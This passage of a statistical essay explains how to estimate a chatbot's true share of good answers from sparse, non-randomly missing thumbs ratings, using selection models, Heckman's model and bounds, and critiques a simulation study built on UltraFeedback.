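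Covariates help once the evaluator also assumes which interactions users rate more often. If users rate bad interactions at least as often as good ones within every topic, the share of good interactions among those rated in each topic is a lower bound on that topic's true share. The traffic-weighted average of these lower bounds is 48.1%, so the range becomes 48.1% to 97.0%. An evaluator who assumed MAR within topics would report 48.1% as the estimate.

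Limiting the difference between rated and unrated interactions narrows the range further, but the narrower range may exclude the true value. If the share of good interactions is 0 to 40 percentage points higher among unrated interactions than among rated ones, 44.4% to 82.3% of all interactions are good, which includes the true 80%. A limit of 10 points fits the log equally well, but it shrinks the range to 44.4% to 53.9%, far below the true value.

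### Two frequencies and three unknowns

A selection model for the chatbot has three unknowns: the share of good interactions (q), the response rate for good ones (g) and the response rate for bad ones (b). The log supplies two equations:

q × g = 0.024

(1 − q) × b = 0.030

The unrated share, 0.946, adds nothing, because the three frequencies must sum to one. The evaluator can pick any q between 0.024 and 0.970, set g to 0.024/q and b to 0.030/(1 − q), and reproduce the log exactly. Two of these solutions are:

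| | Equal response rates | κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share good | 44.4% | 80% |
| Good interactions rated | 5.4% | 3% |
| Bad interactions rated | 5.4% | 15% |
| Predicted thumbs-up | 240 | 240 |
| Predicted thumbs-down | 300 | 300 |
| Predicted unrated | 9,460 | 9,460 |
| Log-likelihood | −2,472.2 | −2,472.2 |

Splitting the log by topic increases the shortfall of equations if every topic has its own three unknowns, since three topics then give six equations for nine unknowns. Morandi and Viswanathan found a family of equally good solutions within each of their topics.

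### Every MNAR fit has an MAR counterpart

The left-hand column of that table is MAR and the right-hand column is MNAR. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, present a general theorem: for any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, there is an MAR model that fits the recorded data exactly as well. For the chatbot, the construction has four steps:

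1. Fit an MNAR model, for example one with 80% good interactions and response rates of 3% and 15%.
2. Rewrite it as a pattern-mixture model: 5.4% of interactions are rated, and 44.4% of rated and 82.0% of unrated interactions are good.
3. Replace the 82.0% with 44.4%, so that unrated interactions resemble rated ones, and keep the other two numbers.
4. Convert back to a selection model: 44.4% of all interactions are good, and users rate 5.4% of them whatever their quality.

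The original model splits the 9,460 unrated interactions into 7,760 good and 1,700 bad, and its counterpart splits them into about 4,204 good and 5,256 bad. The recorded counts are the same under both models. If the log has topics, the evaluator carries out step 3 separately for each topic.

For step 3, the paper's general recipe would take the replacement number from the MNAR model's overall distribution, which is 80% good for the chatbot. Rated interactions would then be 44.4% good and unrated ones 80% good, which is not MAR. Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026) explain in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* that this recipe yields an MAR model only under a special condition, which the chatbot doesn't meet. The steps above instead follow the formula that Molenberghs and colleagues give for tables of counts, which splits the missing cases in the same proportions as the recorded ones.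 The theorem's conclusion holds for thumbs, stars and votes, because results from 1997 guarantee an MAR explanation for any recorded data with a finite number of possible outcomes.

Models that fit the recorded data equally well can give very different estimates, as a survey taken a month before Slovenia's independence plebiscite shows. The government counted anyone who stayed at home as a "no", so the survey had to estimate the share of people who would both attend and vote for independence. Some respondents answered "don't know" to one or both questions. *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (Verbeke, Molenberghs and Beunckens, 2008) compares four MNAR models that reproduce the recorded answers perfectly and have identical likelihoods. Their estimates of this share are 74.1%, 76.4%, 81.9% and 86.7%. All four have the same MAR counterpart, which gives 89.2%.

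The plebiscite result was 88.5%, closest to the MAR estimate. That is evidence for MAR in this survey, but it came from the vote, not the survey data. The chatbot's MAR estimate is wrong by almost 36 points. An analyst who fitted only the model that gives 86.7% would have reported a 95% interval from 85.1% to 88.4%, much narrower than the gap between the models.

Worst-case bounds were useful in Slovenia because far fewer answers were missing. The bounds ran from 69.4% to 90.5% and excluded two estimates, 92.8% and 92.9%, made by discarding incomplete answers. Those estimates ignored the rule that counted absence as a "no".

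### What fit statistics cannot decide

The likelihood gives no basis for choosing between 44.4% and 80% for the chatbot, because any possible log has the same probability under both models. Cross-validation, which fits a model on part of the data and scores its predictions on the rest, fails for the same reason. Under either model, a held-out interaction has a 2.4% chance of a thumbs-up, a 3.0% chance of a thumbs-down and a 94.6% chance of no rating. Goodness-of-fit tests, which compare predicted counts with recorded ones, can't separate the models either, because both match the recorded counts perfectly. A criterion that penalises extra parameters may score one model better because it is simpler, but this isn't evidence about the unrated interactions.

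Some studies nevertheless report a statistical test of MAR. *A goodness-of-fit test for the logistic propensity score model* (2026) revisits data on the mental health of 2,486 children in Connecticut, and 42.7% of the teachers' reports are missing. Earlier researchers had assumed that the chance of a report followed a logistic curve and that one covariate was an instrument, meaning that it was directly linked to the outcome or to missingness but not to both. Under these assumptions, the outcome had a statistically significant effect on missingness, which they took as evidence against MAR. The 2026 paper tests the assumed curve and finds no sign of a poor fit (p-values of 0.604 and 0.556).

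This makes the MNAR model plausible but doesn't rule out MAR. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such a test is valid only if its MNAR model is correct. A researcher who doubts the instrument can explain the same data with an MAR model.

### Models that the data can refute

A model is testable when the data supply more independent frequencies than the model has unknowns. Suppose an evaluator assumes that response rates depend only on whether the interaction was good, not on its topic. With three topics, the model has five unknowns (three shares of good interactions and two response rates) and the data supply six frequencies, which leaves one to test the model.

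The equations imply that, for every topic,

(thumbs-up share)/g + (thumbs-down share)/b = 1

If the evaluator plots each topic's thumbs-up share against its thumbs-down share, the points must therefore lie on one straight line. Writing has shares of 2.7% and 1.5%, and coding has 2.4% and 3.0%. The line through these points meets the thumbs-up axis at 3% and the thumbs-down axis at 15%, which are the true response rates. Factual questions have a thumbs-up share of 1.8%, so the line predicts a thumbs-down share of 6.0%. The log matches this exactly, with 120 thumbs-down in 2,000 interactions. If there had been only 40, the evaluator could have rejected the assumption of common response rates, but a test on 540 ratings would miss smaller violations.

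Passing the test doesn't prove that response rates are common, because MAR within topics fits the same six frequencies and gives 48.1% instead of 80%. The data can refute common response rates, but we need an argument from outside the log to justify preferring them to MAR.

Nabi and Bhattacharya (2022), in *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models*, find testable restrictions in datasets with several incomplete variables. One of their examples is a medical database with gaps in both smoking status and bronchitis diagnosis. They consider an MAR model in which smoking status is missing purely by chance, while the chance of a recorded diagnosis may depend on whatever the database contains about smoking. This model has seven parameters:

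- three for the joint distribution of smoking and bronchitis
- one for the chance that smoking status is recorded
- three for the chance that a diagnosis is recorded, for smokers, non-smokers and people whose smoking status is missing

The recorded data have eight free frequencies, so the model imposes one restriction that can be tested against them. The restriction implies that people with and without bronchitis are equally likely to have their smoking status recorded. A researcher can check this among people with a recorded diagnosis, after weighting them to correct for whose diagnosis was recorded. An earlier criterion did not show that this restriction was testable.

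Nabi and Bhattacharya construct similar tests for two classes of MNAR models. Each test compares a model with a larger one that is untestable because it could fit any recorded data. Thumbs data have only one incomplete variable, satisfaction, and the disputed assumption is that satisfaction doesn't affect whether users rate. Nabi and Bhattacharya note that assumptions of this type, under which no variable affects its own missingness, are often untestable.

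### When an MNAR process can still be ignored

MAR is sufficient for ignoring the missing-data process, but not always necessary. Kano showed in 2014 that a weaker condition is enough for likelihood-based estimates. Morikawa and colleagues study this condition and name it completion-invariant missingness. Each possible pattern of missing answers has a probability given only the answers visible under that pattern. The condition holds if, for every possible full set of answers, these probabilities sum to one across all patterns.

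Suppose a feedback form has three independent yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of a "yes". One third of users answer all three, one third stop after two and one third stop after one. Users who would answer "yes" to the third question have a 1/2 chance of stopping after two questions and a 1/6 chance of stopping after one. For users who would answer "no", these chances are reversed. The process is MNAR because when users stop depends on an answer they never gave. But all users have the same 1/3 chance of answering the third question, so the recorded answers to it are representative. The three probabilities in the condition are 1/3 each and sum to one.

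Morikawa and colleagues prove that, under this condition, methods designed for MAR remain valid, with the same standard errors, for any feature of the complete-data distribution that the recorded data identify. The result doesn't extend to subgroups defined by which answers are missing. Among users who stopped after two questions, 75% would have answered "yes" to the third, compared with 50% overall.

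The result doesn't help with the chatbot's ratings, because an interaction is either rated or unrated, and with one complete and one incomplete pattern the weaker condition is the same as MAR. The ratings fail that condition because the probabilities don't sum to 100%. The sum is 3% + 94.6% = 97.6% for a good interaction and 15% + 94.6% = 109.6% for a bad one. Evaluators could use the result only with richer feedback, such as forms that people leave partly complete.

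Even then, the condition is hard to check from the data. Morikawa and colleagues' test assesses it jointly with an assumed distribution for the complete data. In simulations with 2,000 cases, the test detected violations of the condition in only 8% to 42% of runs. When answers were missing completely at random but had heavier tails than the assumed normal distribution, it rejected in every run. A rejection may therefore mean only that the assumed distribution is wrong.

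## Fitting a selection model

Any share of good interactions from 2.4% to 97.0% fits the example chatbot's log equally well, so a selection model can give a single figure only with information from outside the log. Fitting one takes four steps:

1. Choose a model for the outcome, p(Y|X).
2. Choose a model for the response, p(R|Y,X), that includes Y.
3. Write the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded data under the two models. A rated interaction contributes the probability of its outcome times the probability of a rating given that outcome. An unrated interaction contributes the probability of no rating, summed over every outcome it could have had, or integrated if the outcome is continuous.
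4. Fix any parameter that the data can't determine, and find the values of the others that maximise the likelihood.

### The response ratio decides the answer

For thumbs, the outcome model has one parameter, the share of good interactions q. The response model has two: users rate a fraction g of good interactions and κg of bad ones. With U thumbs-up, D thumbs-down and N unrated interactions, the likelihood is

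(qg)^U × ((1 − q)κg)^D × (q(1 − g) + (1 − q)(1 − κg))^N

The last bracket sums over the two outcomes that an unrated interaction could have had. For any fixed κ, the likelihood is highest when the predicted shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down equal the recorded ones. Dividing one by the other removes g:

(1 − q)κ/q = D/U, so share good = κ/(κ + D/U)

In the example, D/U is 300/240, or 1.25.

| κ | Share good | Good interactions rated | Bad interactions rated |
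|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 62% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 80% | 3.0% | 15% |
| 10 | 89% | 2.7% | 27% |

All four rows have the same likelihood, so the answer depends entirely on κ. Sampling error matters much less. An evaluator who knew that κ was 5 would have a 95% interval from 77% to 83%, while one who knew only that κ was between 2 and 10 would have a range from 62% to 89% before allowing for sampling error. One way to handle the uncertainty about κ is to put a prior on the response rates.

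The number of unrated interactions doesn't appear in the formula. That number matters only because users can't rate more than 100% of bad interactions, which limits κ to about 40.

Comparing two topics requires less information than estimating an average. The formula also implies that the odds of a good interaction are κ × U/D, which is 1.8κ for writing and 0.8κ for coding. If both topics have the same κ, writing's odds are 2.25 times as high as coding's, whatever κ is. The gap in percentage points still depends on κ. It is 10 points (90% against 80%) if κ is 5 and 17 points (78% against 62%) if κ is 2. If κ is 2 for writing and 5 for coding, coding's odds are slightly higher. The same applies to a comparison of two AI models, whose users may differ in how readily they complain.

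### Weighting ratings by a probability that depends on Y

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same figures without a likelihood. It weights each rating by one divided by its chance of being recorded, so that the rating also represents similar interactions that nobody rated. The usual version calculates this chance from covariates alone. With no covariates, every rating in the example gets a weight of 1/0.054, or 18.5, so the estimate stays at 44%.

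When the chance depends on Y, the weights must depend on Y too. Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models*, write the underlying identity as

p(Y) = p(Y, R=1) / p(R=1|Y)

If the response rates are 3% and 15%, each thumbs-up has a weight of 33.3 and each thumbs-down a weight of 6.7. The 240 thumbs-up then represent 8,000 interactions and the 300 thumbs-down represent 2,000.

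The weights must add up to the total traffic, which partially checks the response rates. Rates of 4% and 20% would imply only 7,500 interactions, fewer than the log records, so they can be ruled out. But they also have a κ of 5 and give the same 80%, because the check determines the overall level of the response rates but not their ratio.

Nabi and colleagues show that the method works if and only if the data identify p(R=1|Y) and this probability is above zero for every value of Y, a condition called positivity. The chatbot's log doesn't identify p(R=1|Y). Positivity would also fail if Y had a third value for users who close the window in disgust and those users never left a rating, because there would be no ratings from them to weight up.

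### Heckman's model for continuous scores

Suppose users give a satisfaction score on a continuous scale instead of a thumb. Heckman's selection model has one equation for the score and one for an unrecorded tendency to rate, S:

Y = xβ + ε

S = zγ + u, with a rating recorded if S is above zero

Here xβ and zγ are weighted sums of covariates, and the errors ε and u contain everything else. The model assumes that ε and u are jointly normal, with standard deviations σ and 1 respectively and correlation ρ. If ρ is negative, users who are less happy than their covariates predict are also more likely to rate. If ρ is zero, the data are MAR.

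Y doesn't appear in the second equation, but it enters the response model through the correlation. Writing Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of a rating given the score is

p(R=1|Y,X) = Φ[(zγ + ρ(Y − xβ)/σ) / √(1 − ρ²)]

The course notes *Missing data lecture 12* derive this form and show that the model is equivalent to a normal outcome with a probit response curve that includes Y. In the likelihood, a rated interaction contributes this probability times the normal density of its score. An unrated one contributes an integral over possible scores, which simplifies to Φ(−zγ).

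The average score among rated interactions with given covariates is

xβ + ρσλ, where λ = φ(zγ)/Φ(zγ)

and φ is the normal density. The term λ is the inverse Mills ratio, the average of u among people who rate. It is large when ratings are rare: about 0.2 when 90% of users respond, 0.8 when half do and 2.0 when 5.4% do. With a true standard deviation of 20 points and a ρ of −0.3, the rated average would be 12 points too low at the chatbot's response rate.

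The two-step estimator uses this formula directly:

1. Fit a probit regression of R on z, using all interactions, and calculate λ for each one.
2. Regress the scores on x and λ, using only the rated interactions. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and β then describes everyone.

Evaluators can also maximise the full likelihood. *Foul or Fair?*, a review of simulation studies, favours this if λ is not too closely related to the other covariates. However, Cook, Lee and Newberger (2021) note in *On identification and estimation of Heckman models* that the likelihood can have several peaks and that some published estimates came from the wrong one. They recommend trying a grid of values for ρ to find the highest peak, but only when a valid exclusion restriction is available.

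For thumbs ratings, the bivariate probit model replaces the score with a second threshold, so that the user is satisfied if xβ + ε is above zero. Without covariates, the κ problem recurs. A ρ of zero, which implies that 44% of interactions are good, fits the data exactly as well as a ρ of about −0.48, which implies 80%.

### Identification from the shape of the scores

An exclusion restriction is the assumption that some variable affects the chance of a rating but is unrelated to the outcome given the covariates. In Heckman's model, such a variable belongs in z but not in x. Without such a variable, λ is a function of the same covariates that already predict the score, and only the nonlinearity of λ distinguishes its effect from theirs.

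That curvature is slight, especially when ratings are rare. As zγ rises from −2 to −1, the response rate goes from 2.3% to 15.9% and λ falls from 2.37 to 1.53. At the midpoint, λ is 1.94, compared with 1.95 on a straight line. The regression can therefore barely distinguish selection from an ordinary effect of the covariates. *Heckman imputation models for binary or continuous MNAR outcomes and MAR predictors* warns that this overlap between λ and the covariates inflates standard errors. When the overlap is serious, the review of simulations favours ordinary regression on the observed cases, even though that ignores selection.

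With no covariates, λ is the same for every interaction and an evaluator can't carry out the second step. The full likelihood can still produce an estimate, because selection makes the distribution of rated scores slightly non-normal. Suppose all scores follow a normal distribution, 5.4% of interactions get a rating and ρ is −0.5. The rated average is then a full standard deviation too low, but the skewness of the rated scores, a measure of asymmetry that is zero for a normal distribution, is only −0.014. With 540 ratings, the standard error of the estimated skewness is about 0.1, so an evaluator would need more than 100,000 ratings to detect skewness this small.

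Real skewness causes the opposite problem. Suppose users' decisions to leave a rating are unrelated to their satisfaction, but the scores have a slightly longer lower tail, with a skewness of −0.1. Under a model that assumes normal scores, only selection can produce this tail. Matching it requires a ρ of about −0.77, which would put the true average more than two standard deviations above the average of the observed ratings. A scale with a maximum produces this kind of tail whenever most users are satisfied, because their scores bunch near the top.

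Miao and colleagues give an exact example with skewed scores. Both populations follow an exponential distribution, which starts at zero and has a long upper tail:

- average 0.5, log-odds of recording equal to −log 2 + y
- average 1, log-odds of recording equal to log 2 − y

Two populations can produce identical recorded data even if high scores are more likely to be recorded in one and less likely in the other. Another example, with bounded scores, pairs a population whose scores are missing not at random (MNAR) with one whose scores are missing at random (MAR). In the first, scores are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and higher scores are more likely to be recorded. In the second, higher scores are more common, and every score has a 50% chance of being recorded. The population averages are 0 and about 0.065, but again no amount of recorded data could distinguish the two populations.

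Their theorems show how much a normal distribution adds when it is the right one. If scores are normal and the chance of recording rises or falls steadily with the score along a known curve, the data always identify the variance and the strength of the selection. They may not identify its direction, and therefore the average. Two things can settle this:

- the evaluator knows whether high or low scores are likelier to be recorded
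- the response curve is a probit and not a logistic curve

With a logistic response curve, the model's parameters are unidentified only in special cases, including the pair of normal distributions with averages 1 and 2 described earlier. Even then, at most two sets of parameters fit the data, and an evaluator can test for the problem. Miao and colleagues extend the result to mixtures of normal distributions, which can represent scores with several peaks. With a probit response curve, the data even identify the number of components.

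These results guarantee an answer only with unlimited data. The probit and logistic curves are nearly the same over most of their range, so a result that holds for only one of them depends on the extreme tail, where there are few scores. The assumed distribution of the outcome matters much more than the choice of response curve. In simulations with normally distributed outcomes, Miao and colleagues found that choosing the wrong curve barely affected the estimated average.

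Whether a selection model detects selection can depend on the distribution that the analyst assumes. In one analysis of 3,328 medical spending records, 526 of which lacked the spending amount, Heckman's model found no significant selection, but a mixture of two normal distributions and a selection-t model both did. *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014) covers the selection-t model, which allows for more extreme values than a normal distribution does.

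Cook and colleagues point out that analysts generally can't test the normality assumption without an exclusion restriction. Checking the distribution of the errors requires an estimate of β, and the methods that estimate β without assuming normality also need an excluded variable. More elaborate models don't remove this difficulty. *A Generalized Heckman Model With Varying Sample Selection Bias and Dispersion Parameters* (2020) lets ρ and σ vary with covariates, which would suit data from a chatbot whose users complain more readily about code than about poems. The model does well without an exclusion restriction in the paper's simulations, but the simulated errors follow the distribution the model assumes.

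Another option is to fix ρ at several plausible values, as Cook and colleagues suggest, and report how the results change, much as the table above does for κ. Gorbach, Morris and Carpenter (2026), in *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression*, did this for 264 people in a study of ageing, many of whom had missed a follow-up. The paper's first attempt to estimate ρ failed to converge and put it close to 1. The paper then calculated intervals for the link between memory loss and brain shrinkage over a range of values of ρ. With ρ between −0.1 and 0.1, the interval was 0.64 to 4.36, and with ρ between −0.99 and 0.99 it was 0.02 to 4.97. Both intervals are above zero, so the conclusion that the link is positive didn't depend on knowing ρ.

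### Simulations with right and wrong assumptions

Simulations can show how much each assumption matters, because the researcher knows the true answer. In *Using instruments for selection to adjust for selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, Gkatzionis, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2024) generated datasets of 10,000 people with about half of the outcomes missing. The chance that an outcome was recorded depended on its value, a covariate and an instrument (a variable intended to satisfy the exclusion restriction). The researchers then estimated the covariate's effect, whose true size was 0.100, on the outcome. The supplement to the 2022 preprint of the same title adds tests with errors that aren't normally distributed.

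| Setting | Recorded cases only | Heckman's model | Heckman 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid instrument, normal errors | 0.045 | 0.099 | 95% |
| Valid instrument, skewed (log-normal) errors | 0.033 | 0.102 | 95% |
| Valid instrument, two-peaked errors | 0.022 | 0.097 | 95% |
| Valid instrument, yes-or-no outcome | −0.009 | 0.055 | 72% |
| Instrument also affects the outcome | 0.029 | −0.218 | 0% |

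With a valid instrument, assuming the wrong error distribution did almost no harm. When the instrument was invalid, the estimate had the wrong sign and was further from the truth than an estimate that ignored selection. That instrument had an effect of 0.33 on the outcome, but in the supplement an effect of only 0.1 was enough to make Heckman's model worse than using the recorded cases alone. The estimate for the yes-or-no outcome, which is the closest to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, was poor even with a valid instrument.

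A weak instrument caused no noticeable bias but made the results much less precise. The standard error was 0.016 when the instrument explained 10% of the variation in who responded. It rose to 0.090, nearly as large as the effect itself, when the instrument explained only 0.1%.

These results are more encouraging for an evaluator who wants to know how satisfaction varies with a covariate, such as answer length, than for one who wants the average. Miao and colleagues prove that, with normal errors of constant variance, the data identify the effect of a covariate even when they don't identify the overall level, on which the average depends. In simulations by Gorbach and colleagues, where half of the outcomes and predictors were missing, one version of Heckman's model gave particularly unstable estimates of the level when the data came from a pattern-mixture model. No method they compared was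 reliable in every setting.

Researchers often use Heckman's model without an instrument. *Misaccounting for endogeneity* (Wolfolds and Siegel, 2019) reviewed 165 papers that used the model in leading journals on strategy and organisations, and only 54 claimed to have a valid instrument. In the paper's simulations, the model was often less reliable than ordinary regression when it lacked one.

### An exclusion restriction in a rating interface

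Gkatzionis and colleagues require an instrument to be related to whether the outcome is recorded, and unrelated to the outcome itself given the covariates. Only the first condition can be confirmed from the data. The best argument for the second is random assignment of the instrument. *Missing data lecture 12* describes an HIV survey in Namibia that sent nurses to randomly chosen households. Some nurses may have been better at persuading people to give a saliva sample, but which nurse visited could not have affected whether someone already had HIV.

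The equivalent for a chatbot is a random change to the rating buttons. The operator could show large thumbs under a random half of the answers and small grey ones under the rest. Randomly choosing when to ask users for a rating works similarly. The change must not affect satisfaction, so a pop-up that covers the answer would be a bad choice. It also must not affect what users report, as enlarging only the thumbs-up might.

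Variables already in a log are usually worse instruments. Phone users may rate less often than desktop users, but they may also ask easier questions. Slow answers may get fewer ratings because users have left, but they also annoy people. Leaving such a variable out of the outcome equation doesn't make it a valid instrument, and Cook and colleagues warn that doing so can give worse estimates than ordinary regression.

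Even a perfect instrument leaves work for other assumptions when Y is a thumb. Suppose the example log comes from small buttons, and large buttons on another 10,000 similar interactions bring in 1,000 thumbs-up and 1,000 thumbs-down. The response rate rises from 5.4% to 20%, and the positive share of ratings rises from 44.4% to 50%. Because the true share of good interactions is the same under both layouts, the worst-case bounds shrink to 10% and 90%. A single figure requires an assumption about how selection would change as the response rate rose to 100%:

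- If the gap in quality between rated and unrated interactions is the same under both layouts, the positive share rises in a straight line with the response rate and reaches about 80%. Gkatzionis and colleagues describe a method by Tchetgen Tchetgen and Wirth that uses this assumption.
- If ρ is the same under both layouts, as in the bivariate probit model, the answer is about 62%.
- If κ were the same under both layouts, the positive share of ratings would be too. The difference between 44.4% and 50% counts against this, but if the shares had matched, the experiment would have revealed nothing about κ.

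The first two assumptions fit all the counts perfectly, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. The straight-line estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% margin of error of about 27 percentage points, because it extrapolates a long way from a small difference between two low response rates. Higher response rates help with both problems. If 80% of users responded when shown the large buttons, the worst-case bounds would be only 20 points apart, and the choice of assumption would matter much less.

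## Selection models applied to chatbot feedback

The outside information a selection model needs could come from an operator's rough knowledge of users' rating habits. In May 2026, Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tested whether such knowledge is enough. They took a dataset in which every answer has a quality label, simulated users who rate only some of the answers, and compared seven ways of recovering the true average quality from those ratings.

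### Simulated thumbs on UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback is a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from language models. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 10. Morandi and Viswanathan drew 5,000 prompts at random, treated their 20,000 answers as separate interactions, and counted a score of 7 or more as good. By that rule, 62.5% of the interactions were good.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the prompts into 18 topics, ranging from debugging to creative writing. It left 2,442 prompts unassigned because they had too few close neighbours. The researchers dropped these prompts, which removed 9,768 of the 20,000 interactions (49%). The 62.5% covers all 20,000, but the paper uses it as the target for estimates based on the remaining 10,232. If the dropped prompts were easier or harder than the rest, every error reported below is off by the difference. An operator who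 dropped such prompts would also have no estimate for users with unusual requests.

The simulated ratings come from four rules:

1. Each topic gets a response rate for good interactions, drawn evenly from 2% to 12%.
2. Each topic gets its own κ between 1 and 10, drawn on a logarithmic scale, so that about half the topics have a κ below 3.2.
3. The response rate for bad interactions is the rate for good ones times κ.
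4. Every thumb agrees with the GPT-4 label.

In the main run, users rated 16.7% of interactions, and 26.2% of the ratings were positive. Together with a true quality of 62.5%, these figures imply an overall κ of about 4.7. Morandi and Viswanathan acknowledge that deployed systems usually get sparser feedback, on 0.5% to 5% of interactions.

### Seven estimates from the same ratings

Five of the seven methods are Bayesian, meaning they combine the ratings with prior distributions for the unknown quantities. They differ mainly in what they assume about response rates.

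| Method | Assumed response rates | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | Equal everywhere | 26.2% | |
| Weighting by topic | Equal within a topic | 37.9% | |
| Basic | Equal within a topic | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| Corrected-Global | One for good, one for bad; ignores topics | 37.1% | 18.7% to 58.6% |
| Enhanced | One for good, one for bad, in all topics | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
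| Hierarchical-Sentiment | Two per topic, weak priors | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
| Hierarchical-Informed | Two per topic, informative priors | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

Weighting by topic removes about a third of the raw average's error. It corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but it assumes that annoyed users are as likely to leave a rating as other users within the same topic. The Basic model makes the same assumption and pulls the estimates for topics with few ratings towards the overall average. Its interval is only six points wide, and the upper end is 23 points below the true value.

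Like the straight-line test in the running example, Enhanced assumes that good interactions have one response rate and bad interactions another, and that both rates are the same in every topic. The simulator gave each topic its own rates, so the assumption is false here, and the estimate is 22 points too high.

Hierarchical-Sentiment allows different rates in each topic, which leaves three unknowns but only two counts per topic. The priors have to supply the missing information, and they are less neutral than they look. The average rates for good and bad interactions have the same prior, with a mean of 9%, so the model starts out favouring a κ near 1 and its estimate stays close to the raw average.

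Hierarchical-Informed has the same structure with different priors. The prior for the response rate of good interactions is centred on 7%, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 4% to 11%. The prior for κ is centred on 2.5, with a one-standard-deviation range of 1.4 to 4.6. The prior on quality is as weak as in the other models. The model's estimate is 7.7 points too low, but it is the only one of the five Bayesian models whose interval contains the true value.

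### Stronger bias, repeated runs and cross-validation

Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the comparison with different upper limits on κ. The table shows errors in percentage points.

| Highest κ | Raw average | Weighting by topic | Enhanced | Hierarchical-Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 26.7 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 22.2 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 16.4 | 12.9 |

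Hierarchical-Informed is the least accurate of the seven methods when quality has no effect on rating, and the most accurate at the other three settings. The 12.5-point error is more likely an overcorrection than the slight undercorrection the paper describes, because a prior centered near κ = 2.5 pushes the estimate up when κ is really 1.

They also reran the main setting 50 times with new response rates and new ratings. The 95% interval from Hierarchical-Informed contained the true value in all 50 runs, while the one from Basic never did. Hierarchical-Informed's intervals were typically 40 points wide, and its estimate was too low in 45 runs, with a median error of 5.3 points.

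This test is weaker than it seems because every run had the same true quality, 62.5%. A fixed answer of "50%, give or take 20 points" that ignored the ratings would also have been right 50 times out of 50, with intervals of about the same width. Its error would have been 12.5 points at every setting in the table, within the 4-to-13-point range that the paper reports for its own method. Hierarchical-Informed is clearly more accurate than the fixed answer in the middle two rows, but a convincing test would also include systems with true qualities of 30% and 90%.

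The study's result on cross-validation is more robust. Morandi and Viswanathan scored four of the models by how well they predicted counts left out of the fit (higher is better). Hierarchical-Informed scored −133.6 and Basic −134.7, a difference within the margin of error, although Basic misses the truth by 26 points. This is expected from the equal-fit theorem. Enhanced scored −220.9, so cross-validation rejected the assumption of common response rates, which the data can test. Morandi and Viswanathan advise using such scores only as diagnostics and choosing between models by their accuracy on simulated data where the truth is known.

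### Are priors on rating behaviour enough?

The paper concludes that mild priors on response rates are both necessary and sufficient for recovering average quality. The simulations support the claim that some outside information is necessary, but whether mild priors are sufficient depends on where they are centred.

The prior on the response rate for good interactions is centred at 7%, which is exactly the mean of the 2% to 12% range the simulator draws from. This prior is nearly enough to recover the true quality from the thumbs-up rate alone. Thumbs-up made up 16.7% × 26.2% = 4.4% of interactions in the main run, and dividing 4.4% by 7% gives 62%, the true quality. The prior on κ is less accurate. With 2.8 thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, a κ of 2.5 implies that 47% of interactions are good. The model's estimate of 55% is a compromise between the two. Raising the limit on κ tests what happens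 when the κ prior is wrong, but the response-rate prior is still centred correctly in every row of the table and in all 50 runs.

It would be wrong for many real products. If users rate 0.5% of all interactions and half the interactions are good, the response rate for good ones can't exceed 1%.

Morandi and Viswanathan reply that their priors describe the feedback channel, not the system's quality. They considered a prior on quality itself, centred near 60%, but rejected it because it "would already encode the answer". The distinction is real, because how readily people click thumbs-up or thumbs-down may well stay the same from one model version to the next while quality changes. Someone who has studied the users can also know how readily they click without knowing how good the system is.

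But once an operator has the ratings, the distinction hardly affects the estimate. Suppose a log has twice as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up. By the κ formula, the paper's one-standard-deviation range for κ, 1.4 to 4.6, then implies a quality between 41% and 70%. An operator who accepts that range for κ therefore also accepts this range for quality, whether or not the model has a parameter for quality.

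The weakest part of the paper's argument is its method for setting the priors from a dashboard. Operators can't see response rates for good and bad interactions separately, so the method assumes for convenience that half of all interactions are good. It then centres the prior for the response rate of good interactions on twice the thumbs-up share, and the prior for κ on the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up. For the example chatbot, these central values are 4.8% and 1.25. Putting either one back into the formulas gives a quality of 50%, and the same would happen with any log because the method assumed 50% to begin with.

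If the example log is treated as a single topic with a flat prior on quality, the paper's default priors give an estimate of about 58%, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 81%, which barely includes the true 80%. Priors set by the dashboard recipe give 51%, with an interval from 29% to 74%, which excludes the true value. With that recipe, any other log would also give an estimate close to 51%.

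Morandi and Viswanathan's own figures don't support their argument that the convenient 50% does no harm. They argue that plausible values of quality imply response rates within the priors' one-standard-deviation ranges. But for a product with thumbs-up on 5% of interactions and thumbs-down on 10%, they let quality vary from 30% to 70%, which gives a response rate for good interactions of 7% to 17% and a κ of 0.9 to 4.7. The corresponding ranges in the priors are 4% to 11% and 1.4 to 4.6.

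They call 30% to 70% "wider than is reasonable for any commercial LLM product", yet the deployed system in their introduction had an estimated quality of 83%. That figure comes from an earlier disclosure by Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*. Correcting 34% positive ratings to 83% quality requires a κ of about 9.5, while a κ of 2.5 would have given 56%. High figures aren't unusual. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that by mid-2025 an automated classifier found over four times as many positive follow-ups as negative ones. This puts the positive share above 80%, but only among users who wrote a follow-up that the classifier could label as positive or negative.

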